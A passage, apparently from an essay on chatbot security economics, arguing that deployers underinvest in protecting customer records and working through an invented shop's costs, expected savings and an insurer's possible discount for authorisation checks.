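A deployer has a strong reason to stop its bot from paying false refunds or running up token bills, because it loses its own money. It has less reason to protect customers' records and accounts, because customers bear much of the harm. At Meta, the victims lost their usernames and perhaps their privacy, while the company, as far as is known, had to make repairs, send notices and deal with bad publicity.

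The invented shop shows how this can lead to too little protection. Suppose better authorisation checks and yearly testing would cost it $4,000 a year and cut the annual chance of the leak from 10% to 2%. Each party's expected yearly saving is then 8% of what it would lose in the leak. All the parties together would save 8% of $110,000, or $8,800 a year, so the work is worth doing. The shop would save $4,512 if uninsured, slightly more than the work costs, but only $800 if insured, so with insurance it would have no financial reason to do the work.

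The insurer would save $3,712 a year, so it could offer the shop a $3,300 discount for doing the work, and both would gain. But it would have to know which bots have the checks, and most insurers have little experience of judging them. It could start by asking on the application form whether the shop's chatbot can open a customer's record without other software checking who is asking.
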